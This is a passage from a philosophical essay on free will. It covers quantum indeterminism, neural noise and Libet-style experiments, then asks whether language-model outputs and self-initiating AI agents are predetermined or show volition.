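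The free will theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, which violates MIN, or many worlds, in which a measurement has no single result. *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues, 2009) points out that Bell had already shown that a deterministic theory must violate the kind of independence MIN requires to match the quantum predictions. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) presents the theorem as a contradiction between determinism, independence, free choice and the experimental results. Someone who accepts the results must give up one of the other three, but not necessarily determinism.

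The word "free" in the theorem means only that a response is not a function of the past, which amounts to the openness condition applied to a particle. Conway and Kochen deny that the particles merely respond at random. They argue that adding random numbers to a deterministic theory would not help, since the numbers could exist in advance. The experimenters choose from 40 sets of three directions and 33 single directions, which gives 1,320 combinations, and each combination could have its own list of random results.

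Goldstein and colleagues found the mistake in this argument. The right list depends on both experimenters' choices, so each particle's result would depend on a distant choice, which MIN rules out. If the random results arise only at the time of measurement, all three axioms can be true, so the theorem is consistent with the particles responding by pure chance.

The 2008 proof also assumes that the experimenters choose freely, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that people do. Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, tries to remove this assumption by having the experimenter follow a fixed procedure that a computer could carry out. But his proof still depends on how the particle would respond to different measurements given the same past. A determinist can object that a different measurement would have required a different past.

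Kochen accepts that randomness does not give people free will, any more than tossing a coin to decide what to do would. He thinks the correlations between particles matter more and speculates that similar ones in the brain might lead to free will. This does not help with the source condition, because a correlation between random events adds no control over how they turn out, just as there is no more control over how two dice land if they always match.

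### From molecules to behaviour

If some events are undetermined, they might matter in many places in the brain. Nerve cells produce electrical signals by letting charged particles through *ion channels*, tiny protein pores. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels to neuronal noise* describes how heat makes each channel flip at random between open and closed, each flip taking less than a millionth of a second.

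This noise can change the signal as it travels. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, simulated the thin fibres that carry nerve impulses. In one type of fibre, the height of a single impulse could vary by up to 20 millivolts along the way, and its duration by up to half a millisecond. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, are noisier still. An impulse that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of a chemical that affects the next cell, but more often than not it doesn't, according to Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*.

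Much of this noise may average out. Suppose 100 synapses each have a 30% chance of releasing their chemical. On average 30 will, and the typical variation is about 4.6, or 15% of the average. With 10,000 synapses the average is 3,000 and the variation about 46, or only 1.5%. But the remaining variation is more likely to affect whether a cell fires if the cell is already close to its threshold.

Noise can also be predetermined. Heat is the motion of molecules, which is deterministic in classical physics, so the past could fix when a channel flips even if the flip were unpredictable. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* gives evidence on both sides about the variable activity of the brain's outer layer. Some of the variation may come from unmeasured causes, such as input from elsewhere in the brain, and cells respond quite reliably when experimenters inject a current directly into them.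 But the release of chemicals at a synapse involves too few molecules for their random behaviour to average out.

Potter and colleagues argue that undetermined events affect whole brains. Some philosophers think *decoherence*, in which contact with the surroundings makes quantum systems behave more classically, insulates large objects from quantum chance. Potter and colleagues reply that decoherence explains only why we never see a mixture of two large-scale results, and does not determine which one we get. They accept that chance averages out in simple systems such as planetary orbits, at least for a very long time. But they think brains are chaotic, so tiny differences between molecules could grow until they affect behaviour.

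If atoms are not deterministic, this is a good reason not to assume that brains are. But it does not show how often an undetermined event changes an action, or whether such events ever affect the choices people care about.

Potter and colleagues go further and argue that even classical physics leaves the future open. An exact position would typically need infinitely many decimal places, but a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. They conclude that physical quantities have no exact values, and that in a chaotic system the missing digits eventually affect how the system behaves. I doubt this argument, because a limit on the information in a region does not obviously prevent a particle there from having an exact position, and in Bohm's theory every particle has one.

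### Flies with nothing to look at

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, looked for unpredictability in behaviour itself. They tethered fruit flies inside an evenly lit cylinder and continuously measured how hard each fly tried to turn left or right. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* describes three groups of flies. One group saw only featureless white, and turning changed nothing they saw. Two control groups could turn their surroundings, which had a single black stripe for one group and a uniform pattern for the other.

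If a fly's brain only turned input into output, a fly with constant input should have behaved steadily, apart from some random noise. The flies in the white cylinder kept making sudden turns, so the researchers analysed the time gaps between turns. If turns occur purely at random, at a constant average rate of one per second, about one gap in 22,000 should last more than ten seconds. The flies' gaps looked more like a *Lévy* pattern, in which long gaps are much more common. In one such pattern with the same average gap, about one in 160 is that long.

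The researchers also tried to predict each fly's behaviour from its own past. One method used a single linear formula for the whole record, while another relied most on earlier moments that resembled the present one. The second method predicted the behaviour better, which suggests that the flies' brains are *nonlinear* systems, in which small changes can have disproportionate effects.

The results rule out the simplest kind of randomness and make it unlikely that the flies were just reacting to their surroundings. They do not show that the turns were undetermined, because a deterministic system such as the logistic map can also be nonlinear and irregular. A nonlinear brain with some real chance in it could produce the same pattern of turns. The experiment is better evidence that flies start activities from within, which a deterministic animal could also do.

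### Brain activity before a decision

The best-known experiments on human choice seem to suggest that actions are not open. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. People watched a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins such acts unconsciously, though he thought people could still veto them.

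In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned people's brains as they chose between a left and a right button. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single nerve cells in twelve epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

| Study | Earliest sign before the reported urge or decision | Accuracy on single choices |
|---|---|---|
| Libet, 1983 | About 350 milliseconds | Made no predictions |
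| Soon, 2008 | About 7 seconds, or up to 10 allowing for the scanner's delay | About 60% for left or right |
| Fried, 2011 | About 700 milliseconds | Over 80% for an approaching decision to move |

Soon's result attracted attention even though the prediction was weak. It was correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program can do about as well using only a person's previous choices, since people rarely choose left and right completely at random. The early brain activity might therefore reflect a slight bias that the person could still go against.

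Fried's predictions are more impressive, but they came later and concerned whether a person was about to decide to move. They suggest that deciding to move takes time and that people notice the decision only near the end. This is a problem for anyone who thinks an act begins with a conscious choice, but less so for Helen Steward, who counts absent-minded scratching as action. If the agent is the whole animal, its unconscious brain activity may be part of how it settles what to do.

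In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential may not reflect a decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. The activity x changes in each short time step Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, activity levels off around 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the person moves only when noise raises the activity to the threshold.

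A simpler example shows how this could produce a readiness potential. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin, and we stop when it first reaches 5. One toss earlier it must have been at 4, and two tosses earlier at 3. If we line up many runs by their endings and average them, the average climbs steadily towards 5, even though each toss was equally likely to move the counter up or down. Libet similarly lined up his recordings by the moment of movement before averaging them. On Schurger's account, the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and close to when people report the urge.

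Schurger's team tested the model by playing clicks at random moments and asking people to move as soon as they heard one. As the model predicts, the fastest responses tended to follow a slow drift that looked like the start of a readiness potential. In 2020, however, Eoin Travers and colleagues searched recordings for similar drifts at times when people did not move, and found that they were rare. This counts against the idea that such drifts happen all the time, but it does not restore Libet's interpretation. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had found in 2016 that people could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential began, until about 200 milliseconds before it would have started.

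Flexing a finger for no reason is also unlike most choices that matter. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the choice could decide which charity received $1,000, and in others both charities received the same amount whatever the person chose. The readiness potential appeared before the meaningless choices but was weak or absent before the meaningful ones. Libet's result may therefore not apply to the choices for which we praise or blame people.

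None of these experiments shows that choices are predetermined. Brain activity that appears half a second before an act need not make the act inevitable, and activity that predicts the act 80% of the time clearly does not. The noise in Schurger's model does not show that choices are open either. It stands for whatever the model leaves out, which could be real chance or unmeasured causes. If it is real chance, the luck objection applies, because the threshold crossing that starts the movement would be something that happens to the person.

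### What a record of behaviour cannot show

Even with better experiments, a record of behaviour cannot settle whether a person's actions were predetermined. Suppose someone presses left or right twenty times. A deterministic machine following a fixed list could produce any of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, and so could twenty undetermined choices, including the sequence in which every press is to the left. Openness depends on whether the person could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, and nobody can restore a brain and its surroundings to exactly the same state and try again.

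Recording the brain as well would help only up to a point. If scientists could correctly predict every choice from earlier brain states, in all kinds of circumstances, that would be strong evidence that those states fix what people do. A success rate of 60% or 80% is much harder to interpret, because the errors might come from chance or from measuring too few cells. And if Bohm's theory is true, even perfect instruments could not fully reveal the facts that fix a quantum event.

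Determinism is still partly testable through the theories that imply or exclude it. Some spontaneous collapse theories predict slightly different results from standard quantum mechanics, so an experiment could in principle favour a theory that includes real chance. Bohm's theory and the textbook view make the same predictions, so people have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity or how much they dislike instant effects at a distance.

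### Whether physics can settle the question alone

Steward doubts that physics alone could settle the matter, because determinism covers every fact, including that her binoculars are broken and that there are no hedgehogs on Mars. We can't get from deterministic physics to determinism about everything without also assuming that the physical facts fix all the others. Steward argues that this assumption is metaphysical, so philosophers are entitled to dispute it. In her view, the laws of physics allow economic and political events but do not determine them.

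Steward is right that no experiment in physics directly tests this assumption. But she can accept that animals in the same physical state are in the same mental state. In that case, if physical laws fixed every future arrangement of particles, they would also fix every animal's future mental states and movements. To avoid this, Steward has to deny that physical laws alone fix where all the particles go, at least inside animals. That is a claim about matter, so physicists could find evidence against it.

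Her argument is more useful as a warning about the limits of current evidence. Physicists test their laws mostly on simple systems that they can isolate, and nobody has shown that those laws alone determine what a whole animal does. Refuting determinism would be much easier for physics, since a single undetermined decay anywhere would make it false. But an undetermined decay in a distant star would not leave open which route a cat takes.

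## Whether the output of an AI model is predetermined

Nobody can put a brain back into an earlier state to see whether it would do the same thing again. Engineers can come much closer with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can save every number in it and run it again. These models often answer the same question differently each time. Most of this variation has causes that engineers can identify and sometimes remove, even though it may make the output look undetermined.

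### How a model produces a word

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Training gives the model billions of numbers, its *weights*, which stay the same while people use it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a cycle that repeats for every token:

1. The program uses the weights to calculate a score for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far.
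2. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw from those probabilities. This is *sampling*.
4. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

Softmax gives a token with score s the probability

e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens)

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how far the highest scores dominate. Suppose there are just three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, e², e¹ and e⁰ are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token's probability is therefore 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.67. To pick a token, the program can draw a number between 0 and 1 and see which token's range it falls in.

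| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Range at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Range at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.87 | 0 to 0.87 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 to 1 |

A draw of 0.80 picks the second token at temperature 1 but the first at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually skip the draw and take the highest-scoring token.

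The first two steps work like the closed three-state machine, since each text should lead to exactly one set of probabilities. Any openness in the output must come from the draw or from how the computer does its arithmetic.

### Where the draws come from

Most programs get their draws from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed rule that turns each number into the next. The starting number is the *seed*. A very small generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 1 it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. Dividing these by 16 gives draws of 0.50, 0.69, 0.63, 0.31, 0.75 and 0.94. With the three tokens' probabilities at temperature 1, the program would pick the first, second, first, first, second and third. Anyone who starts from 1 will get the same sequence, even though it looks haphazard.

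Many programs instead add a random amount to each score and pick the token with the highest total (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*), but the seed fixes those amounts too. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a test in which two computers with the same type of chip ran 1,000 prompts with fixed seeds. The scores and tokens matched to the last bit in all 10,000 runs. On a different type of chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million.

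Anthropic now watermarks the text written by its model, Claude. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), when several words would do, a secret key and the few preceding words determine which comes next, so that someone with the key can later recognise the pattern. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look random, but pi fixed them all beforehand. The comparison slightly overstates the key's role, because the choice also depends on other random numbers. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes the method as a tournament in which the program first draws many candidates from the model's probabilities, then uses the key to choose between pairs of them and breaks ties at random.

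According to *Generator*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, the user can supply a seed, or the library can take one from the clock or the computer's source of random numbers. That source may draw on physical noise, such as tiny variations in the timing of hardware events. If quantum chance affects the noise, the seed may be undetermined.

But an undetermined seed opens the future only until the program reads it. After that, the seed fixes every draw, much as the open three-state machine's arrival in A at tick 3 fixes its arrival in B at tick 4. The two-part account needs the output to be open when the system produces it. (Someone who describes the system without mentioning the seed will find several possible outputs, but this is at most the agent-level possibility that Christian List defends.)

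### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

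In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified one reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A server handles several people's requests together, in a *batch*, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The paper rejected the common explanation that the differences arise because parallel processors in a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time. When a language model runs, its additions normally do not depend on which processor finishes first, and repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result.

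Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

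A rounding error can have this effect when two tokens have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change then swaps first and second place. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the answers can differ from that point on. Rounding errors can also change which token is sampled at a higher temperature, but in the three-token example this happens only if the draw falls very close to 0.67 or 0.91. This helps explain why Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when two systems shared a seed, even though their scores were not exactly equal.

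Changing the batch does not always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batches. Only a batch of eight changed the output, starting at token 58. The effect is still large enough to matter in practice. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

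The remedy used to slow models down considerably. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, it raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. Xin and colleagues reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model whose developers built the remedy into both training and everyday use.

This variation does not require chance. Xin and colleagues treat the output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the operator's configuration and the batch, so if all of these are the same, the output is too. Users find the answers unpredictable because they cannot see the other people's requests in the batch, but whether an answer was predetermined depends partly on whether those requests were predetermined.

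Even a program that uses no random numbers may not have a strictly predetermined output. If the textbook reading of quantum mechanics is right, an undetermined radioactive decay could occasionally flip a bit in the computer's memory. Engineers try to prevent such errors, and nobody would credit a program with volition because one occurred.

### The model and everything around it

A model by itself only turns text into probabilities. Most people use it as part of a larger system, which may also search the web, query databases and draw on earlier conversations. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service system that handles a refund dispute. Its actions depend on the customer's messages, the order records, the company's current policy and the time of day. A single different token may make it pass the case to a member of staff instead of looking up the order. Fixing the random seed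 would make the sampling repeatable, but the output could still change if a web page the system uses changed.

We cannot conclude that everything a deployed system does is predetermined just because its model is deterministic, since the output also depends on inputs that the code does not fix, such as what the customer writes and what the database contains. But the past and the laws of nature may still fix those inputs, so this does not show that anything is open.

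If the customer's next message is undetermined until she sends it, so is the system's reply. Once the message arrives, the weights, the seed and the batch may allow only one reply. The customer, if anyone, settles what the reply will be by sending her message.

### A quantum generator

To keep the draws themselves from being predetermined, someone could replace the pseudorandom generator with a quantum device. The software *qr-sampler* already lets a language model take its random numbers from photon detectors and other physical sources. The supply of random bits is no obstacle, since a press release from Fraunhofer IPMS, a German research institute, describes a quantum device that produces more than four billion a second, enough for 125 million draws at 32 bits each.

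Such a system could meet the openness condition each time it picked a token if quantum events are undetermined, but not if Bohm's theory or the many-worlds interpretation is true. Even if quantum events are undetermined, much of the openness would be in small matters. Anthropic points out that "2 + 2 =" has one clear best continuation, whereas a description of cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Helen Steward likewise expects the openness in a cat's hunt to be mostly in the details, but she thinks the cat settles those details itself.

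The quantum device does not help the system meet the source condition. The scores are still 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a draw of 0.80 still picks the second token. The weights and the text determine these probabilities, and the device supplies the draw that determines which token is picked. Counting the device as part of the system does not give the system control over the pick. The luck objection applies here as it did to the altered clock, which did not gain control over its hand by containing the radioactive sample.

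The model can contribute a great deal, for example by making one token 99% likely. But it contributed just as much when the generator had a seed, and a larger contribution would leave less open. By the same reasoning, a person whose brain only set the odds and left the outcome to chance would not meet the source condition either.

### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also denies that random draws give a model free will, but for different reasons. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, asks whether language models can deserve praise or blame. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

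1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, which means that an agent's acts express commitments it can answer for.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity for *self-attributed action*.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Models that use the transformer, the usual design for language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
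5. Therefore, these models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

To support the first premise, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment, even if a bad one.

In the second premise, *intentionality* means being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog", the thought is about the dog and means something to that person. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so Keshet calls its intentionality *derived*. *Self-attributed action* means treating what one does as one's own. For example, someone who breaks a promise they intended to keep can recognize and admit the failure, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is just faulty.

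The third premise separates Keshet from libertarians. Keshet explains that free will depends only on acting for reasons and owning what one does, not on indeterminism. The argument would therefore work equally well whether every token was predetermined or none was. Keshet's earlier description of free will, as an ability to determine one's actions that outside causes alone do not account for, may sound like the openness condition, but the later explanation rules out that reading.

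Keshet defends the fourth premise by arguing that training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, not what they mean. The argument draws on the philosopher John Searle, who held that following rules for handling symbols is not the same as understanding them, and on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only connects them with other symbols. Keshet thinks models that also process images still rely mainly on text. Keshet also argues that sampling does not help, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", and that step-by-step reasoning does not help either, because a model can produce several solutions and select the most common one without recognising anything as a reason for it.

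Keshet is right about sampling, but the rest of the fourth premise is less certain. Keshet says that developers use sampling only after training, which is no longer generally true. Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues both describe reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model trained this way has learned more than which words usually follow which. This weakens an argument that relies on how models learn, though it doesn't show that a model's words mean anything to it.

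Keshet also replies to *functionalists*, who hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of the causal role it plays, so a computer with the right organisation could have both. Keshet answers that a system's states may mean nothing to it even if its inputs and outputs match a person's. But functionalists usually care about how a system works inside as well. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough by itself, but this simply denies functionalism and will not persuade anyone who accepts it.

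Compatibilists object that free will requires only the right kind of causes, such as a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this for the sake of argument but says that AI models still lack free will, because statistical correlations govern what models do, and models neither recognise reasons nor endorse their outputs. The contrast between correlations and reasons is not convincing, because electrical signals between nerve cells govern what people do, and people can still respond to reasons.

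It is hard to know what would show that a model regarded an answer as its own. Whether it responds to reasons is easier to test, because a compatibilist can check whether its answers change when the relevant facts change and stay the same when they don't. The number of other people using the server is irrelevant to a maths problem, so the 33 answers that changed with the load count slightly against the claim that the model responds to reasons.

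## Whether AI systems that start tasks have volition

A language model computes nothing between requests, but some AI systems now check an inbox, write an essay or tidy up files when nobody has just asked them to. This is *self-initiation*, starting an activity without an outside instruction for that activity at that time. It can look like evidence of a will, since we often learn what people want from what they do when left alone. Engineers call such systems *agents*, meaning programs in which a model uses tools and takes many steps in a row, but the name doesn't imply agency in the philosophical sense.

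### How an unprompted task begins

Something outside the model has to run it, such as a timer, an event like a finished download, or a loop that feeds the model's last output back as its next input.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools, used to rely on a timer called a "heartbeat", which normally fired every 30 minutes. Suppose an OpenClaw agent wrote to its owner at half past two about an overdue invoice, although nobody had contacted the agent since breakfast. The message would have come about roughly as follows:

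1. The timer reached the end of its interval.
2. The program checked that it was within the agent's active hours, that the agent was not busy and that the owner's checklist was not empty.
3. It sent the model a stored instruction, in the place where a user's message would normally go. This told the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly and give a fixed reply if nothing needed attention.
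4. The model read the checklist, which included a line about urgent emails, and used a tool to open the inbox.
5. It wrote about the invoice instead of giving the fixed reply, and the program delivered the message.

OpenClaw's developers wrote the instruction and set the usual interval. The owner wrote the checklist, and a supplier sent the invoice. The model treated this email as urgent, which the checklist had left open. Nobody asked for this message at half past two, so it counts as self-initiated, but people had asked in advance for messages of this kind. If the owner had never made a checklist, the timer would still have run the model, which would have had to determine what needed attention without one.

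OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat. According to its *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". The job usually runs every 30 minutes, and the owner can edit or delete it. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer for another agent.

An event, rather than a timer, can trigger an agent. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a case in which a notice that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes triggered the agent. The agent then picked its own tasks from built-in routines for checking and improving its system. Its developers had barred it from making payments, publishing or making destructive changes.

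The timer explains why the OpenClaw agent's model ran at half past two, but not why it wrote about the invoice. The timer alone therefore doesn't show that nothing was up to the agent, just as an alarm clock that wakes someone at seven doesn't settle whether it is up to them when they get up. What the model wrote depended on its weights, the text it was given and any random draws. If those draws came from a seed, only one message was possible given the state of the computer and the contents of the inbox. The same question about volition arises for a chatbot that answers a prompt.

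### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents without a checklist, which would have given them some indication of what people wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the program restarted the model with its full history, including a private note the model had just written to itself. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who replied but did not usually start conversations. They could not run code.

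Each agent received a standing text, called the system prompt, that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." All the agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted their behaviour into three patterns. Some agents planned and carried out projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophised about their own nature. The table gives the number of runs in each pattern.

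| Model | Temperature | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find food. It devised an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. A Gemini agent predicted that its first act in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to chaos theory and wrote that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves", which is close to what Wolfram suggests about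 humans.

The study shows that a model can produce organised activity over many steps without a task. It is weaker evidence that the activity came from the model alone, because the prompt included an instruction to explore. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the line "you must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying.

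The choice of model mattered. Three of the six models each showed a single pattern in all their runs. If each pattern had been equally likely in every run, the chance of at least three models being this consistent would have been about 2%. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, and does not claim that the agents are conscious.

None of this shows whether the agents had more than one possible future. Random draws make little difference at such low temperatures. In the earlier three-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the first token's probability from 67% to over 99%. At temperature 0 there is normally no draw at all, yet Grok showed a different pattern in each run. If the company serving the model applied that setting, the differences must have come from something else, such as the operator's replies or rounding errors that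 vary with server load, and those causes could have been predetermined.

Opus's consistency is also weak evidence that its course was fixed, since a process that isn't predetermined can take the same course three times. A more useful experiment would repeat one run with the same seed, batches and operator replies. Identical results would suggest that these inputs determine what the agent does, even if it seems to act freely.

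### Newer agents with nothing to do

Szeider's agents were unusually active. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, a folder of public-service records and one of several vague instructions, such as "Do what you want." In 80.3% of the 1,800 runs with vague instructions, the agent wrote no file before it reached the limit on steps or time. In 18.7%, it produced a document or a task of its own. When the instruction was to write a short summary, 86% of runs produced something.

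Nearly all of the idle agents still read the records, often several times. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of the apparent lack of initiative may have come from being unable to ask. The agents also ran at a temperature of 0.7, well above Szeider's settings, so more randomness did not by itself bring more initiative.

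Kozachek and Srivastava deliberately prevented outside changes to the folder. No messages arrived, and only the agent changed the files, so a file written at step 30 could not be a response to something that had arrived at step 29. The design is much like the plain white cylinder around the tethered flies and has the same limit, because activity that comes from within can still be predetermined.

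Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, found much more activity in newer models. They left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 for thirty hours each on a simulated island with some cubes, a rock and a ring. A controlling program said "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the program restored the island and wiped the agent's context but kept the agent's notes. The agents built towers, tested the island's physics, drew patterns and invented sports. One spelled out its name in cubes and set up a game of bowling with the rock. Another drew butterflies and sailboats and never climbed onto a raised platform.

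All thirteen started from the same island and the same files, but this doesn't show that each had several futures open to it, because the openness condition requires the *whole* state of the world to be the same. The random draws and the load on the servers presumably differed between runs. The hourly reset followed real time, so even a slow reply could have changed what an agent managed to write down before its context disappeared.

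Sometimes an agent rested. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, one wrote that it was resting at the edge of its galaxy, and it answered each of the next few prompts with a single dot. This is about as close as an agent can come to doing nothing when a loop keeps prompting it for output. Helen Steward considers the power to refrain essential to agency, but we can't tell from the dots whether the agent could have kept building in exactly the same circumstances.

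The instructions also influenced the agent here, since a file described it as curious and easily bored. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such wording might matter. The researchers ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks, with internet access and a budget to live on. The original prompt described each agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals". After the researchers removed this and described the agents as artificial life, the share of "spontaneous" messages rose steeply. The researchers made other changes during the study, and they say they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything the agents developed on their own.

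They also counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. A reply that took 20 minutes would count, and so would a message sent when a timer went off. The OpenLife agents could eventually change the timer's interval themselves, which the ordinary OpenClaw agent did not do. An agent that sets its own timer has some influence over when it next acts. But it is already running when it sets the timer, and the researchers set the first one.

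When agents do pick their own tasks, they can be repetitive. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sometimes forgot to record what it had done and then set itself the same task in the next run. The paper also found that the agent's tasks followed the statistical patterns in the model's training. Like the digger wasp's routine, this behavior is evidence of rigidity, not of predetermination.

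### Do people start it all?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not regard robots and similar systems as acting on their own. In a passage that List quotes, Nyholm describes their agency as part of a collaboration in which people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. A self-driving car, for example, does not start a trip until somebody gives it a destination.

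Nyholm's description also fits the OpenClaw agent, whose owner wrote the checklist. It fits the island less well, because nobody there asked for bowling. The researchers did start the run, but if that counted as initiating the game, parents would count as initiating everything their children do.

List thinks that the capacity for initiative is a matter of degree. It depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. A drone that guards a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody foresaw has more of it than a car waiting for a destination. In any case, List does not require initiative for free will. He compares a chatbot between prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a while. What matters is whether the system meets three conditions when it is active:

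- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

The third condition involves two tests: whether the system would have acted differently without the intention, and whether it would have acted the same way again with the same intention in similar circumstances. An experiment by Cloos and colleagues bears on the first test. An agent did worse on a task when they deleted its notes on a technique the task needed, and better when they deleted a false belief. If such notes count as beliefs, they affect what the agent does.

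A thermostat could pass a similar test, because changing its target temperature changes when the heating comes on. List avoids giving thermostats free will by asking whether we *need* to describe a system as choosing. We can describe a thermostat as "believing" that the room is too cold, but a mechanical description works just as well and is simpler. A chess computer looks more like an agent, since it considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest. But we can also treat it as a rule that takes each position on the board to exactly one next position, so List does not count it as free either. (He notes that this may be cheating if we need the computer's scoring rule to say which position comes next.)

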